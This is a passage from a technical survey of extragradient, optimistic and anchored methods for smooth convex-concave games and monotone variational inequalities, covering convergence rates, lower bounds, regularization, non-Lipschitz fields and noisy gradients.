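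Let $\delta$ now be the smallest probability in the equilibrium. The rate is geometric, but its exponent contains a factor $e^{-c/\delta}$, where $c$ depends on the starting point. For $c = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this factor is about $2 \times 10^{-9}$. Lazarsfeld and colleagues also construct $2 \times 2$ games on which such a factor is unavoidable.

The best iterate does better, at least as measured by the gap. In $2 \times 2$ games with an interior equilibrium, starting from uniform strategies, the smallest gap in $T$ steps is at most of order $\sqrt{\log T/T}$. The distance to equilibrium has no such guarantee, because for every $T$ there is a $2 \times 2$ game in which all of the first $T$ iterates are at least $1/3$ from equilibrium in total variation (half the sum of absolute differences in probabilities, added over the two players).

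Lazarsfeld and colleagues' proof of a geometric rate assumes a unique equilibrium, which extragradient's rate does not require. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) notes that games built from people's preferences typically have infinitely many equilibria. It shows that optimistic multiplicative weights still eventually converges geometrically if at least one equilibrium gives every action positive probability.

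### Balls in other norms

The error bound holds for every affine field on a polyhedron, monotone or not, but extragradient's key inequality requires a Minty solution. Without one, a small residual still means a solution is nearby, but extragradient may never reach a point with a small residual.

*On the Role of Geometry in Solving Variational Inequalities* (Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan, 2026) studies problems without monotonicity whose feasible set is an $\ell_p$ ball, the set of vectors with $\sum_i |z_i|^p \le 1$, or with every $|z_i| \le 1$ when $p = \infty$. It shows that for every fixed $p$ other than 2, finding an approximate solution is PPAD-complete even when the field is affine. PPAD is a class of search problems whose solutions always exist, and researchers believe that its complete problems have no efficient algorithm. The balls for $p = 1$ and $p = \infty$ are polyhedra, so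 the error bound applies there, but it does not remove the hardness. Matrix games are monotone, so the hardness result does not apply to them.

For $p = 2$, the Euclidean ball, Anagnostides and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for every affine field. At a solution on the boundary, $-F(z)$ must point straight out of the ball, in the direction of $z$, so $Mz + q = -\lambda z$ for some $\lambda \ge 0$. This is a linear system once $\lambda$ is known, and the algorithm finds $\lambda$ by bisection.

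For other values of $p$ between 1 and infinity, the outward direction has entries $|z_i|^{p-2}z_i$. Solving for $z_i$ gives a curved function of the other variables, and many such curves can be combined to simulate logic gates. On the Euclidean ball, the curvature has to come from the field $F$ instead, and the problem is PPAD-complete there too when $F$ is quadratic.

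## Any smooth convex-concave game: how fast the guarantees are

The geometric rates in the last three sections all depend on a constant of the game, such as the curvature $\mu$ or the error-bound constant $C$, which can be arbitrarily bad. This section assumes only that $f$ is convex-concave on a closed convex set $Z$, that $F$ is Lipschitz with constant $L$, and that some saddle point $z^*$ lies at distance $D$ from the starting point $z_0$. Guarantees still exist for all such games, but the rate depends on which point the method returns and how we measure its error.

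### Averages reach a duality gap of order 1/T

Korpelevich's proof for the extragradient method used monotonicity only once, to discard an inner product. If we keep that inner product and replace $z^*$ with an arbitrary point $z \in Z$, the same steps give

$$2\eta\langle F(\bar z_k), \bar z_k - z\rangle \le \|z_k - z\|^2 - \|z_{k+1} - z\|^2 - (1 - \eta^2L^2)\|z_k - \bar z_k\|^2,$$

where $\bar z_k = (\bar x_k, \bar y_k)$ is the trial point. For $\eta \le 1/L$ we can drop the last term. Summing over $T$ steps, every distance except the first and last cancels, so

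$$\frac1T\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\langle F(\bar z_k), \bar z_k - z\rangle \le \frac{\|z_0 - z\|^2}{2\eta T}.$$

For $z = (x, y)$, the tangent inequalities show that $f(\bar x_k, y) - f(x, \bar y_k)$ is at most the inner product on the left. Let $(\hat x, \hat y)$ be the mean of the trial points. Convexity in $x$ and concavity in $y$ then give $f(\hat x, y) - f(x, \hat y) \le \|z_0 - z\|^2/(2\eta T)$ for every pair of responses. With $\eta = 1/L$,

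$$\text{gap}(\hat x, \hat y) \le \frac{LR^2}{2T},$$

where $R$ is the distance from $z_0$ to the farthest point of $Z$. On an unbounded set, the same bound holds for best responses restricted to a ball of radius $R$ around $z_0$.

Nemirovski (2004) proved that no method using only gradients can improve on the order $1/T$ for the duality gap. Minimizing a single convex function with the same Lipschitz constant is easier, because Nesterov's accelerated gradient method reaches an error of order $1/T^2$.

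The averaging step needs convexity and concavity, which games between neural networks lack. That is one reason to ask what the last iterate does.

### The last iterate is slower

Take $f(x, y) = \sigma xy$ on the whole plane, with $0 < \sigma \le L$, and start at distance 1 from the origin. An extragradient step multiplies the squared distance by $1 - \eta^2\sigma^2 + \eta^4\sigma^4$. For each fixed $\sigma$ this is geometric convergence. But suppose we fix the number of steps $T \ge 2$ first and then choose $\sigma = L/\sqrt T$. Since $\eta \le 1/L$, the factor is at least $1 - 1/T$, so after $T$ steps the squared distance is still at least $(1 - 1/T)^T \ge 1/4$. The residual, which is just $\|F\|$ when there are no constraints, is therefore

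$$\|F(z_T)\| = \sigma\|z_T\| \ge \frac{L}{2\sqrt T}.$$

On the square $[-2, 2]^2$ the iterates are the same, and the duality gap at $z_T$ is at least $L/\sqrt T$.

Averaging does much better on the same game. Let $T = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 1/(2L)$, so $\sigma = 0.01L$. The players make almost eight turns around the saddle point, while their distance from it falls only from 1 to 0.88. The mean of the trial points is within 0.04 of the saddle point, because points on opposite sides of it largely cancel.

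In 2020 Golowich and colleagues proved lower bounds of this order for every method that repeats a fixed linear rule when $F$ is affine, including extragradient and the optimistic gradient method. Golowich, Pattathil and Daskalakis also proved, in *Tight last-iterate convergence rates for no-regret learning in multi-player games*, that the last iterate of the optimistic method attains a gap of order $1/\sqrt T$. They assumed that both $F$ and its derivative matrix are Lipschitz.

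Gorbunov, Loizou and Gidel (2022), in *Extragradient Method*, removed that assumption for extragradient without constraints. An extragradient step is a plain gradient step on the field $z \mapsto F(z - \eta F(z))$, and the last-iterate rate would follow easily if that field were co-coercive. The field is co-coercive when $F$ is affine but may not be otherwise, even if $F$ itself is co-coercive, so they proved the rate directly.

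A short version of the direct proof, from Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng's *Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm* (2022), shows that $\|F(z_k)\|$ never increases. Let $G = F(\bar z_k)$.

1. Without constraints, $z_k - z_{k+1} = \eta G$. Monotonicity between these two points gives $\langle F(z_k) - F(z_{k+1}), G\rangle \ge 0$.
2. Similarly, $\bar z_k - z_{k+1} = \eta(G - F(z_k))$. The Lipschitz condition and $\eta L \le 1$ give $\|G - F(z_{k+1})\| \le \|G - F(z_k)\|$.
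3. Squaring and expanding the second inequality leaves $\|F(z_{k+1})\|^2 \le \|F(z_k)\|^2 - 2\langle F(z_k) - F(z_{k+1}), G\rangle$, and by the first inequality the inner product is not negative.

It remains to show that $\|F(z_k)\|$ was small at some point. The trial step has length $\eta\|F(z_k)\|$, and the key inequality of the extragradient proof limits the sum of the squared trial steps to $D^2/(1 - \eta^2L^2)$. The smallest of the first $T$ residuals therefore satisfies the bound below, and so does the last. With $\eta = 1/(\sqrt2L)$,

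$$\|F(z_T)\| \le \frac{2LD}{\sqrt T}.$$

### Constraints and the tangent residual

On a constrained set, $\|F\|$ can be large at a solution on the boundary, so it is the wrong measure. The natural residual is zero at every solution, but Cai and colleagues found bilinear games in which it rises from one extragradient step to the next, so we can't assume that the last residual is the smallest.

They used the tangent residual instead. At a point $z$, let $N(z)$ be the set of vectors $v$ with $\langle v, z' - z\rangle \le 0$ for all $z' \in Z$. These are the directions that point straight out of the set, and in the interior the only one is zero. Let $c(z)$ be the projection of $-F(z)$ onto $N(z)$, which is the part of the players' preferred move that the boundary blocks. The tangent residual is

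$$r(z) = \|F(z) + c(z)\|,$$

the length of what remains. On a box, we compute it by deleting every coordinate of $F$ that would push a variable through a wall.

The tangent residual is never smaller than the natural residual, and it can be much larger. Minimizing $(x+1)^2/2$ over $[0, 1]$ has its solution at $x = 0$, where the wall blocks the whole move and both residuals are zero. At $x = 0.001$ nothing is blocked, so the tangent residual is 1.001 while the natural residual is 0.001. A small tangent residual is thus a stronger statement. It also bounds the gap: for any $z' \in Z$,

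$$\langle F(z), z - z'\rangle = \langle F(z) + c(z), z - z'\rangle + \langle c(z), z' - z\rangle \le r(z)\,\|z - z'\|,$$

since the second inner product is never positive.

Cai and colleagues proved that extragradient never increases the tangent residual, on any closed convex set and for any step below $1/L$. Their first proof rested on a polynomial identity of degree eight in 27 variables, which they found by computer. A later version adds seven inequalities, each with weight 1 or 2, and shows that the total is a sum of two squares. The resulting bound is

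$$r(z_T) \le \frac{3D}{\eta\sqrt{1 - \eta^2L^2}\,\sqrt T},$$

which is $6LD/\sqrt T$ for the best step. On a set of diameter $R$, the duality gap is at most $R$ times as large. This matches the lower bound in its dependence on $T$, $L$ and the distances, so only the constant is left to improve.

For the optimistic method, they could not show that the tangent residual decreases. They used a computer search over combinations of several squared norms to find a quantity that does decrease, $r(z_k)^2 + \|F(z_k) - F(\bar z_{k-1})\|^2$. It gives the same $1/\sqrt T$ rate for step sizes below $1/(2L)$.

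### Tikhonov regularization: add curvature, accept a bias

A faster last iterate requires a change to the method. One old idea is to give the game the curvature it lacks. Choose $\varepsilon > 0$ and replace $F$ with

$$F_\varepsilon(z) = F(z) + \varepsilon(z - z_0).$$

Tikhonov regularization of a game adds $\tfrac\varepsilon2\|x - x_0\|^2$ to the first player's cost and subtracts $\tfrac\varepsilon2\|y - y_0\|^2$ from the second player's payoff. Facchinei and Pang cover the technique in Chapter 12. The regularized game's gradient field is strongly monotone with constant $\varepsilon$, so the game has exactly one solution $z_\varepsilon$, and extragradient converges to it geometrically.

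That solution is not a saddle point of the original game, but we can bound the error. The variational inequality for $F_\varepsilon$, tested at $z^*$, gives $\langle F(z_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon(z_\varepsilon - z_0), z^* - z_\varepsilon\rangle \ge 0$. Minty's form gives $\langle F(z_\varepsilon), z_\varepsilon - z^*\rangle \ge 0$. Adding the two and dividing by $\varepsilon$ leaves

$$\langle z_\varepsilon - z_0, z^* - z_\varepsilon\rangle \ge 0, \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad \|z_\varepsilon - z_0\| \le \|z^* - z_0\|.$$

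The inequality holds for every saddle point, so $z_\varepsilon$ is no farther from $z_0$ than the nearest saddle point is, and it converges to that point as $\varepsilon \to 0$. Since $-F_\varepsilon(z_\varepsilon)$ lies in $N(z_\varepsilon)$, the tangent residual of the original game at $z_\varepsilon$ is at most $\varepsilon\|z_\varepsilon - z_0\| \le \varepsilon D$. In the game $xy$ with $z_0 = (1, 0)$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the regularized solution is about $(0.0001, 0.01)$, which is about 0.01 from the saddle point $(0, 0)$.

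A smaller $\varepsilon$ reduces the bias but slows convergence. Suppose $L = D = 1$, there are no constraints, and we want $\|F\| \le 0.01$. Setting $\varepsilon = 0.005$ allots half of this tolerance to bias, and the iterate must then come within 0.005 of $z_\varepsilon$. Wadia and colleagues' factor for strongly monotone fields guarantees this after about 8,500 extragradient steps, compared with 40,000 for the unregularized bound above. For a target of 0.001, the counts are about 122,000 and 4 million.

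Up to a logarithm, the number of steps grows like $L/\varepsilon$, so the residual falls like $1/T$. With plain gradient steps, the number of steps would grow like $(L/\varepsilon)^2$, and the speedup would be lost. The argument also works on any closed convex set if we measure the final error by the natural residual, since that residual changes by at most $2 + L$ times the distance moved.

### From regularization to anchoring

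Solving one regularized game accurately and then stopping has two drawbacks. We must fix the target accuracy in advance, and the logarithm is the price of solving to high accuracy from a cold start. We can instead let $\varepsilon$ shrink as the method runs and take only one step for each value. A gradient step on $F_\varepsilon$ is

$$z_k - \eta F_\varepsilon(z_k) = z_k + \beta(z_0 - z_k) - \eta F(z_k), \qquad \beta = \eta\varepsilon.$$

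The regularizer has become a pull towards the starting point, known as anchoring.

The pull should fade quickly, because an iterate that stays close to the regularized solution has a residual of about $\varepsilon_k D$. But the pull also draws the iterate toward that solution, which moves as $\varepsilon_k$ shrinks. With $\beta_k = 1/(k+2)$, the pull roughly halves the iterate's distance to the solution between steps $k$ and $2k$, and $\varepsilon_k$ halves over the same steps. If the pull faded much faster, the iterate would fall behind. This heuristic argument suggests the right rate. Since $\varepsilon_k$ is about $1/(\eta k)$, the residual should be of order $LD/k$ for step sizes proportional to $1/L$, without the logarithm.

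Yoon and Ryu (2021), in *Accelerated Algorithms for Smooth Convex-Concave Minimax Problems*, proved this for unconstrained games by anchoring both halves of the extragradient step:

$$\begin{aligned}\bar z_k &= z_k + \tfrac{1}{k+2}(z_0 - z_k) - \eta_k F(z_k), \\ z_{k+1} &= z_k + \tfrac{1}{k+2}(z_0 - z_k) - \eta_k F(\bar z_k).\end{aligned}$$

The step size starts at $0.618/L$ and decreases to about $0.437/L$ by a fixed formula. The last iterate then satisfies

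$$\|F(z_k)\|^2 \le \frac{27L^2D^2}{(k+1)(k+2)}.$$

The proof tracks the quantity

$$V_k = \tfrac{\eta_k}{2}(k+1)(k+2)\|F(z_k)\|^2 + (k+1)\langle F(z_k), z_k - z_0\rangle,$$

which never increases. Showing this takes only monotonicity between $z_k$ and $z_{k+1}$ and the Lipschitz condition between $\bar z_k$ and $z_{k+1}$, the same two facts that made extragradient's residual decrease. At the start, $V_0 = \eta_0\|F(z_0)\|^2 \le \eta_0L^2D^2$. By Minty's form, the inner product in $V_k$ is at least $\langle F(z_k), z^* - z_0\rangle \ge -D\|F(z_k)\|$. So a term that grows like $k^2\|F(z_k)\|^2$, minus one that grows like $kD\|F(z_k)\|$, stays below a constant. That forces $\|F(z_k)\|$ down like $1/k$.

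In the limit of very small steps, the methods become continuous flows, which show how the pull works. On $xy$ the ordinary gradient flow circles the saddle point at a constant distance. The anchored flow $dz/dt = -F(z) + (z_0 - z)/t$, started at distance 1, is at distance $|\sin(t/2)|/(t/2)$ at time $t$. Because the starting point stays fixed while the flow rotates, the pull partly cancels itself over each turn and damps the circling.

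Anchoring is slower than extragradient on easy games. On $xy$ with $\eta = 0.5$, extragradient takes 67 steps to reduce the distance to the solution from 1 to 0.001. The anchored method takes about 2,000, because the pull toward its starting point keeps it about $2/k$ from the solution after $k$ steps. In the worst case, anchoring is faster. With $L = 1$ and $\eta = 1/\sqrt2$, extragradient takes about 7,400 steps to bring $\|F\|$ below 0.01 on the game $0.0165\,xy$, whereas the anchored method takes at most 519.

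Yoon and Ryu's theorem covers every monotone Lipschitz field on the whole space, but not constrained problems. For those, Cai and colleagues point to a 2020 method by Diakonikolas that reaches $1/T$ up to a logarithmic factor. It builds on Halpern's 1967 iteration for fixed points, which at each step applies a map that never increases the distance between two points and mixes the result with the starting point.

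### Why gradients alone cannot beat 1/T

The matching lower bound uses games of the form $f(x, y) = \langle Ax - b, y - c\rangle$, where $A$ is a symmetric matrix with norm at most $L$ and $b = Ac$. The saddle point is $(c, c)$, and the players start at zero. Each gradient evaluation lets them multiply by $A$ once more. After $T$ evaluations, $x$ is a linear combination of $b, Ab, \dots, A^{T-1}b$, and the error $b - Ax$ equals $A\,p(A)\,c$, where $p$ is a polynomial of degree at most $T$ with $p(0) = 1$ and is the only part of the error that depends on the method.

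Along an eigenvector of $A$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the error is $\lambda p(\lambda)$ times the corresponding component of $c$. The polynomial $\lambda p(\lambda)$ has degree at most $T + 1$ and slope 1 at zero. By Bernstein's inequality, a polynomial of degree $n$ with absolute value at most $M$ on $[-L, L]$ has slope at most $nM/L$ at zero. For every choice of $p$, the maximum of $|\lambda p(\lambda)|$ over possible eigenvalues in $[-L, L]$ is therefore at least $L/(T+1)$.

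Yoon and Ryu adapt a construction of Nemirovsky's that packs the bad eigenvalues into one game with $T + 2$ variables per player. Every method that moves within the span of past gradients then has

$$\|F(z_T)\| \ge \frac{LD}{2\lfloor T/2\rfloor + 1}.$$

Updating the players alternately does not help. With more variables, the lower bound extends to every deterministic method that uses only gradients. Extragradient with anchoring is therefore optimal up to a constant factor. If each step counts as two gradients, the upper and lower bounds on the squared residual differ by a factor of about 100.

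Sohrabi, You and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerated and Stable Convergence with Anchored Generalized Optimistic Method*, get the optimal order with one gradient per step. They add the pull to Popov's method and use slightly different sizes for the trial step and the real step:

$$\begin{aligned}\bar z_k &= z_k + \beta_k(z_0 - z_k) - \eta(1 - \beta_k)F(\bar z_{k-1}), \\ z_{k+1} &= z_k + \beta_k(z_0 - z_k) - \eta F(\bar z_k),\end{aligned}$$

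with $\beta_k = 2/(k+6)$ and a constant $\eta$ below $1/(2\sqrt3L)$. The squared residual is at most about $264L^2D^2/(k+6)^2$ when $\eta$ is near that limit. An anchored version of Popov's method from 2021 already had this order, but with step sizes that change by a more complicated formula. The main advance of Sohrabi and colleagues concerns noisy gradients. They also compare the pull to weight decay, a standard penalty on the size of a neural network's weights, except that it is centered on the starting point and fades out, so it leaves no bias in the limit.

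The table compares the guarantees for $L = D = R = 1$ and a target of 0.01. If we ignore constants, a $1/\sqrt T$ rate reaches that target in 10,000 steps and a $1/T$ rate reaches it in 100. The rows about $\|F\|$ are for unconstrained games.

| Method | Measure | Guarantee after $T$ steps | Steps | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extragradient, average | duality gap | $1/(2T)$ | 50 | 100 |
| Extragradient, last iterate | $\|F\|$ | $2/\sqrt T$ | 40,000 | 80,000 |
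| Anchored extragradient, last iterate | $\|F\|$ | about $5.2/T$ | 519 | 1,038 |
| Anchored optimistic, last iterate | $\|F\|$ | about $16.2/(T+6)$ | about 1,620 | about 1,620 |
| Lower bound for all gradient methods | $\|F\|$ | | | at least 100 |

The anchored optimistic method needs half as many gradients per step, but the proven bound on its total gradient count is still higher. This may be due more to a loose proof than to the method itself.

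If a method can also use the derivative matrix of $F$, and that matrix is Lipschitz, the optimal rate for the tangent residual is $T^{-2.5}$. In September 2026, Zhang, Chen and colleagues reached this rate in *Optimal High-Order Methods for Solving Monotone Variational Inequalities* with an accelerated anchoring scheme that they derived in dialogue with the AI model ChatGPT 6 Astra.

### When F is not Lipschitz

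All these rates assume a finite $L$. Without it, a constant step can fail even for a single player. For example, minimizing $\tfrac23|x|^{3/2}$ gives a field of size $\sqrt{|x|}$, whose slope is infinite at the minimum. Extragradient with a constant step $\eta$ moves away from the minimum whenever $0 < |x| < \eta^2$, because the trial step overshoots the minimum.

Khobotov's rule halves the step until $\eta\|F(z_k) - F(\bar z_k)\| \le \beta\|z_k - \bar z_k\|$ for a fixed $\beta < 1$. In the example with $\beta = 1/2$, the rule accepts steps of at most $0.75\sqrt{|x|}$, so the steps shrink as the player approaches the minimum. Each iteration then reduces $|x|$ by at least 18% if the search starts from a large enough step.

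The halving always ends if $F$ is merely continuous and $z_k$ is not a solution. *A Class of Iterative Methods for Solving Nonlinear Projection Equations* (Sun, 1996) uses the fact that $\|z_k - \bar z_k\|/\eta$ never decreases as $\eta$ shrinks. The right side of the rule, divided by $\eta$, therefore stays above a positive number, while $\|F(z_k) - F(\bar z_k)\|$ tends to zero by continuity, so the rule holds once $\eta$ is small enough.

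Once the rule has accepted a trial point, there is a better choice than reusing $\eta$ for the real step. The projection inequality and the rule together give

$$\langle F(\bar z_k), z_k - \bar z_k\rangle \ge \frac{1-\beta}{\eta}\|z_k - \bar z_k\|^2 > 0,$$

while Minty's form gives $\langle F(\bar z_k), z^* - \bar z_k\rangle \le 0$ for every solution. So the hyperplane through $\bar z_k$ perpendicular to $F(\bar z_k)$ separates the current point from the whole solution set. Projecting $z_k$ onto that hyperplane and then onto $Z$ gives

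$$z_{k+1} = P_Z\big(z_k - \rho_kF(\bar z_k)\big), \qquad \rho_k = \frac{\langle F(\bar z_k), z_k - \bar z_k\rangle}{\|F(\bar z_k)\|^2}.$$

The step has the same direction as in extragradient, but its length is set geometrically, without a Lipschitz constant. Each iteration reduces the squared distance to every solution by at least $\rho_k^2\|F(\bar z_k)\|^2$. On $xy$, the step equals the proximal point step for any $z_k$ and any $\eta$. From $(1, 0)$ with $\eta = 0.5$, it reaches $(0.8, 0.4)$, whose squared distance to the solution is 0.8, compared with 0.8125 for extragradient.

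Sun proves that these iterates converge to a solution whenever $F$ is continuous and pseudo-monotone and a solution exists. Under the same conditions on $F$, a solution exists exactly when the iterates stay bounded. The game $e^x$ on the whole line has no solution, so the iterates go to infinity. In his experiments, Sun moved 1.95 times the distance to the hyperplane, and the theorem allows any factor strictly between 0 and 2.

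Solodov and Svaiter (1999) reduced the computation in the line search. They project once, then look for the trial point on the segment between $z_k$ and the projected point, so each attempt requires an evaluation of $F$ but no new projection. This matters when projection is slow.

Continuity alone gives convergence without a rate, since nothing stops the steps from shrinking. A condition on how fast $F$ may change restores one. In the simplest case of the growth condition in *Extragradient and Past Extragradient Methods for $(L_0,L_1)$-Lipschitz Variational Inequalities*, for differentiable $F$, the norm of the derivative matrix is at most $L_0 + L_1\|F(z)\|$. For example, $F(x) = e^x - 1$ has no Lipschitz constant on the whole line but satisfies this with $L_0 = L_1 = 1$. The step size is

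$$\eta_k = \frac{\nu}{L_0 + L_1\|F(z_k)\|},$$

with $\nu$ a constant below about 0.56. Starting at $x = 5$ with $\nu = 0.5$, the first step size is about 0.0034, and it rises to 0.5 near the solution. A constant step that is safe on the whole interval $[0, 5]$ must stay below 0.0067 throughout.

On closed convex sets, the average of the trial points, weighted by step size, has a Minty gap of order $1/T$, as in the Lipschitz case. But the constant contains the factor $e^{L_1D}$, because $F$ may grow that much between the solution and the starting point. Without constraints, the bound on the residual of the best iterate has no exponential factor. A line search works when $L_0$ and $L_1$ are unknown, and the total number of halvings is finite. If $F$ is also strongly monotone, the last iterate converges geometrically, with step sizes that do not depend on $\mu$. The paper leaves the last iterate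 for $F$ that is only monotone to future work.

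## The game xy with noisy gradients

So far both players have computed exact gradients. With large datasets they usually estimate each gradient from a few random samples, which adds noise. In the simplest model, the players see $F(z) + \xi$ instead of $F(z)$, where the coordinates of $\xi$ are independent with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and every evaluation draws fresh noise. For $f = xy$ we can compute the effect of this noise exactly.

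### One step size leaves a floor

As before, $J$ sends $(x, y)$ to $(y, -x)$. Write $u_k$ and $v_k$ for the noise in the trial step and the real step. One extragradient step is

$$z_{k+1} = z_k - \eta\big(J(z_k - \eta(Jz_k + u_k)) + v_k\big) = (1 - \eta^2)z_k - \eta Jz_k + \eta^2Ju_k - \eta v_k.$$

Let $m_k$ be the mean squared distance to the saddle point. The noise has mean zero and does not depend on $z_k$, so the cross terms vanish and

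$$m_{k+1} = (1 - \eta^2 + \eta^4)\,m_k + 2\sigma^2\eta^2(1 + \eta^2).$$

Setting $m_{k+1} = m_k$ gives the level at which the method settles:

$$m = 2\sigma^2\,\frac{1 + \eta^2}{1 - \eta^2}.$$

At $\eta = 0.5$ this is $3.33\sigma^2$. As $\eta$ shrinks it tends to $2\sigma^2$, not to zero. Each step reduces the squared distance by a fraction of about $\eta^2$, while the noise adds about $2\sigma^2\eta^2$, so a smaller $\eta$ scales both effects down by about the same factor.

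Shrinking the steps over time doesn't help either. For $\eta < 1$, the recursion makes $m_{k+1}$ a weighted average of $m_k$ and the floor for the current step size, which is always at least $2\sigma^2$. For $\eta \ge 1$, $m_k$ cannot fall. So the mean squared distance never drops below the smaller of its starting value and $2\sigma^2$. Hsieh, Iutzeler and colleagues (2020), in *Explore Aggressively, Update Conservatively*, put noise in only one of the two coordinates, which halves the noise term. They also found that the iterates stay a positive distance from the solution on average, for every sequence of step sizes and however small the noise.

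The average of the iterates does converge. For any constant step size below 1, adding up the steps shows that the average of $K$ iterates has a mean squared distance from the equilibrium of about $2\sigma^2/K$ when $K$ is large.

### A large trial step and a small real step

Hsieh and colleagues repaired the last iterate by giving the two steps different sizes, a large $\gamma$ for the trial and a small $\eta$ for the real step. On $xy$ the update becomes

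$$z_{k+1} = z_k - \eta(\gamma z_k + Jz_k) + \eta\gamma Ju_k - \eta v_k.$$

Apart from the noise, this is a plain gradient step of size $\eta$ on a game with curvature $\gamma$ for both players. When the two sizes are equal, shrinking the step also removes the curvature. With separate sizes the curvature stays, and the floor is

$$m = \frac{2\sigma^2\,\eta(1 + \gamma^2)}{2\gamma - \eta(1 + \gamma^2)},$$

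which tends to zero with $\eta$. The last column of the table gives the number of steps needed to shrink the starting squared distance a millionfold when there is no noise.

| Trial step | Real step | Floor | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $3.33\sigma^2$ | 67 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | $2.01\sigma^2$ | about 5,530 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | $0.13\sigma^2$ | 288 |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | $0.013\sigma^2$ | about 2,770 |

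To remove the floor altogether, the real step has to shrink as the method runs. Hsieh and colleagues proved that the last iterate converges to a solution with probability 1 for every monotone Lipschitz field on the whole space, provided that the trial steps start small enough and

$$\sum_k \gamma_k\eta_k = \infty, \qquad \sum_k \eta_k^2 < \infty, \qquad \sum_k \gamma_k^2\eta_k < \infty.$$

The first sum measures the total pull toward the solutions, and the other two measure the accumulated noise. Equal step sizes can't satisfy all three conditions, but $\gamma_k = \gamma/k^{0.1}$ and $\eta_k = \eta/k^{0.9}$ do. The noise variance may grow with the squared distance to the solutions.

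### Rates with curvature, with co-coercivity and without either

If $F$ is strongly monotone, plain gradient steps are enough. With noise of total variance $V$, the contraction proof gives

$$m_{k+1} \le (1 - 2\eta\mu + \eta^2L^2)\,m_k + \eta^2V.$$

The pull is now proportional to $\eta$ and the noise to $\eta^2$, so the floor goes to zero as the step size does. Steps of about $1/(\mu k)$ bring the mean squared distance down to roughly $V/(\mu^2k)$ once $k$ is well past $\kappa^2$. *Extragradient Method with Variance Reduction for Stochastic Variational Inequalities* (Iusem, Jofré and colleagues, 2017) traces such shrinking-step methods to Robbins and Monro's work on solving equations from noisy observations.

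For the curved game with $\mu = 0.1$, the bound is $200\sigma^2/k$. On $xy$ with a constant trial step of 0.5, the same calculation applies with $\mu = 0.5$ and $V = 2.5\sigma^2$, and real steps of about $2/k$ give $10\sigma^2/k$. So a game with no curvature can be easier under noise than one with a little, because the trial step supplies curvature of 0.5, compared with 0.1 in the curved game. Hsieh and colleagues proved the $1/k$ rate for all affine monotone fields. For other monotone fields they needed an error bound, and their rate was only $k^{-1/3}$.

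When a co-coercive game has many equilibria, noise moves the players along the solution set. In the earlier game where only the sums $x_1 + x_2$ and $y_1 + y_2$ matter, exact gradient steps leave the difference $x_1 - x_2$ unchanged, so noise accumulates in it. With a constant step size of 0.05, the variance of this difference grows by $0.005\sigma^2$ per step without limit. The size of $F$ is therefore a better measure of progress than the distance to any one solution.

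*Last-Iterate Guarantees for Learning in Co-coercive Games* (Chandak, Tamizholi and Bambos, 2026) analyzes plain noisy gradient steps in unconstrained co-coercive games. With step sizes of order $t^{-2/3}$, the mean of $\|F(z_t)\|^2$ at the last iterate is at most of order $\log(t)/t^{1/3}$. The noise variance may be as large as $\sigma^2(1 + \|z_t\|^2)$, so it need not vanish at an equilibrium, as earlier last-iterate rates for these games required. Averaged over the run, the squared norm falls faster, at a rate that can come arbitrarily close to $t^{-1/2}$.

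If $F$ is only monotone, the classical guarantee is for averages. Juditsky, Nemirovski and Tauvel (2008), in *Solving variational inequalities with Stochastic Mirror-Prox algorithm*, ran mirror-prox on a compact set with independent noise in its two steps and variance at most $V$ everywhere. With a constant step size tuned to the number of steps $T$, the expected duality gap of the averaged trial points is at most

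$$\max\left\{\frac{7\,\Omega^2L}{4T},\ 7\,\Omega\sqrt{\frac{2V}{3T}}\right\},$$

where $\Omega$ measures the size of the set. In Euclidean distance it is the distance from the starting point, the set's center, to its farthest point. For $xy$ on the square $[-1, 1]^2$, the two terms are $3.5/T$ and $11.4\sigma/\sqrt T$. Reaching a gap of 0.1 takes 35 steps by the first term, and about 13,100 by the second when $\sigma = 1$. In high dimensions no method can improve on the order $L/T + \sqrt{V/T}$.

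The compact set matters when the noise grows with distance. *On Same-Sample and Independent-Sample Stochastic Extragradient for Monotone Variational Inequalities* (Yoon and Loizou, 2026) constructs games on unbounded sets where both the last iterate and the average of extragradient with steps $1/\sqrt{k+1}$ diverge to infinity. For steps that shrink like $k^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between $1/2$ and 1, the paper recovers a high-probability bound of order $k^{-(1-\alpha)}$ on the gap of the average.

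### The last iterate in merely monotone games

In 2026, last-iterate rates for general monotone fields reached order $t^{-1/4}$ with one noisy gradient per step. The methods use anchoring, the fading pull toward the starting point, and need no separate trial gradient:

$$z_{t+1} = P_Z\big(z_t + \beta_t(z_0 - z_t) - \eta_t(F(z_t) + \xi_t)\big), \qquad \beta_t \sim \frac1t, \quad \eta_t \sim t^{-s}.$$

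To see which exponent $s$ is best, compare this sequence with a shadow sequence that follows the same rule without noise.

1. The shadow follows a regularized game with curvature $\beta_t/\eta_t$, so its residual is of order $\beta_t/\eta_t = t^{s-1}$.
2. The pull shrinks the squared distance between the two sequences by a fraction of order $1/t$ per step, while the noise adds about $\eta_t^2 = t^{-2s}$. The two balance when the squared distance is of order $t^{1-2s}$. For $s > 1/2$ this goes to zero, and the error from taking finite steps is too small to matter.
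3. The residual is Lipschitz, so the noise adds at most a multiple of $t^{1/2-s}$ to it. Setting $s - 1 = 1/2 - s$ gives $s = 3/4$ and a total residual of order $t^{-1/4}$.

Sohrabi and colleagues proved this rate for $\|F\|$ without constraints, assuming the noise variance is at most $\sigma^2 + c^2\|F(z)\|^2$ for some constant $c$. For constrained problems, Zheng, Li and So, and separately Ito and colleagues, could reach $t^{-1/4}$ only by fixing the number of steps in advance. Methods that can stop at any time reached $t^{-1/5}$.

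Kim and Alacaoglu (2026), in *Improving the Last-Iterate Guarantees of Anytime Algorithms for Stochastic Monotone Variational Inequalities*, removed that difference in September. They first bounded the natural residual, because it is Lipschitz even on unbounded sets, and then derived a bound on the gap from it. Their analysis allows the noise variance to grow like $\sigma^2 + B^2\|z - z_0\|^2$, for a constant $B$. This covers the noise from estimating a matrix product $Az$ with one random column of $A$, which grows with $z$ and need not vanish when $F$ does. Sohrabi and colleagues' assumption can miss this case.

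### Spending samples to reduce the noise

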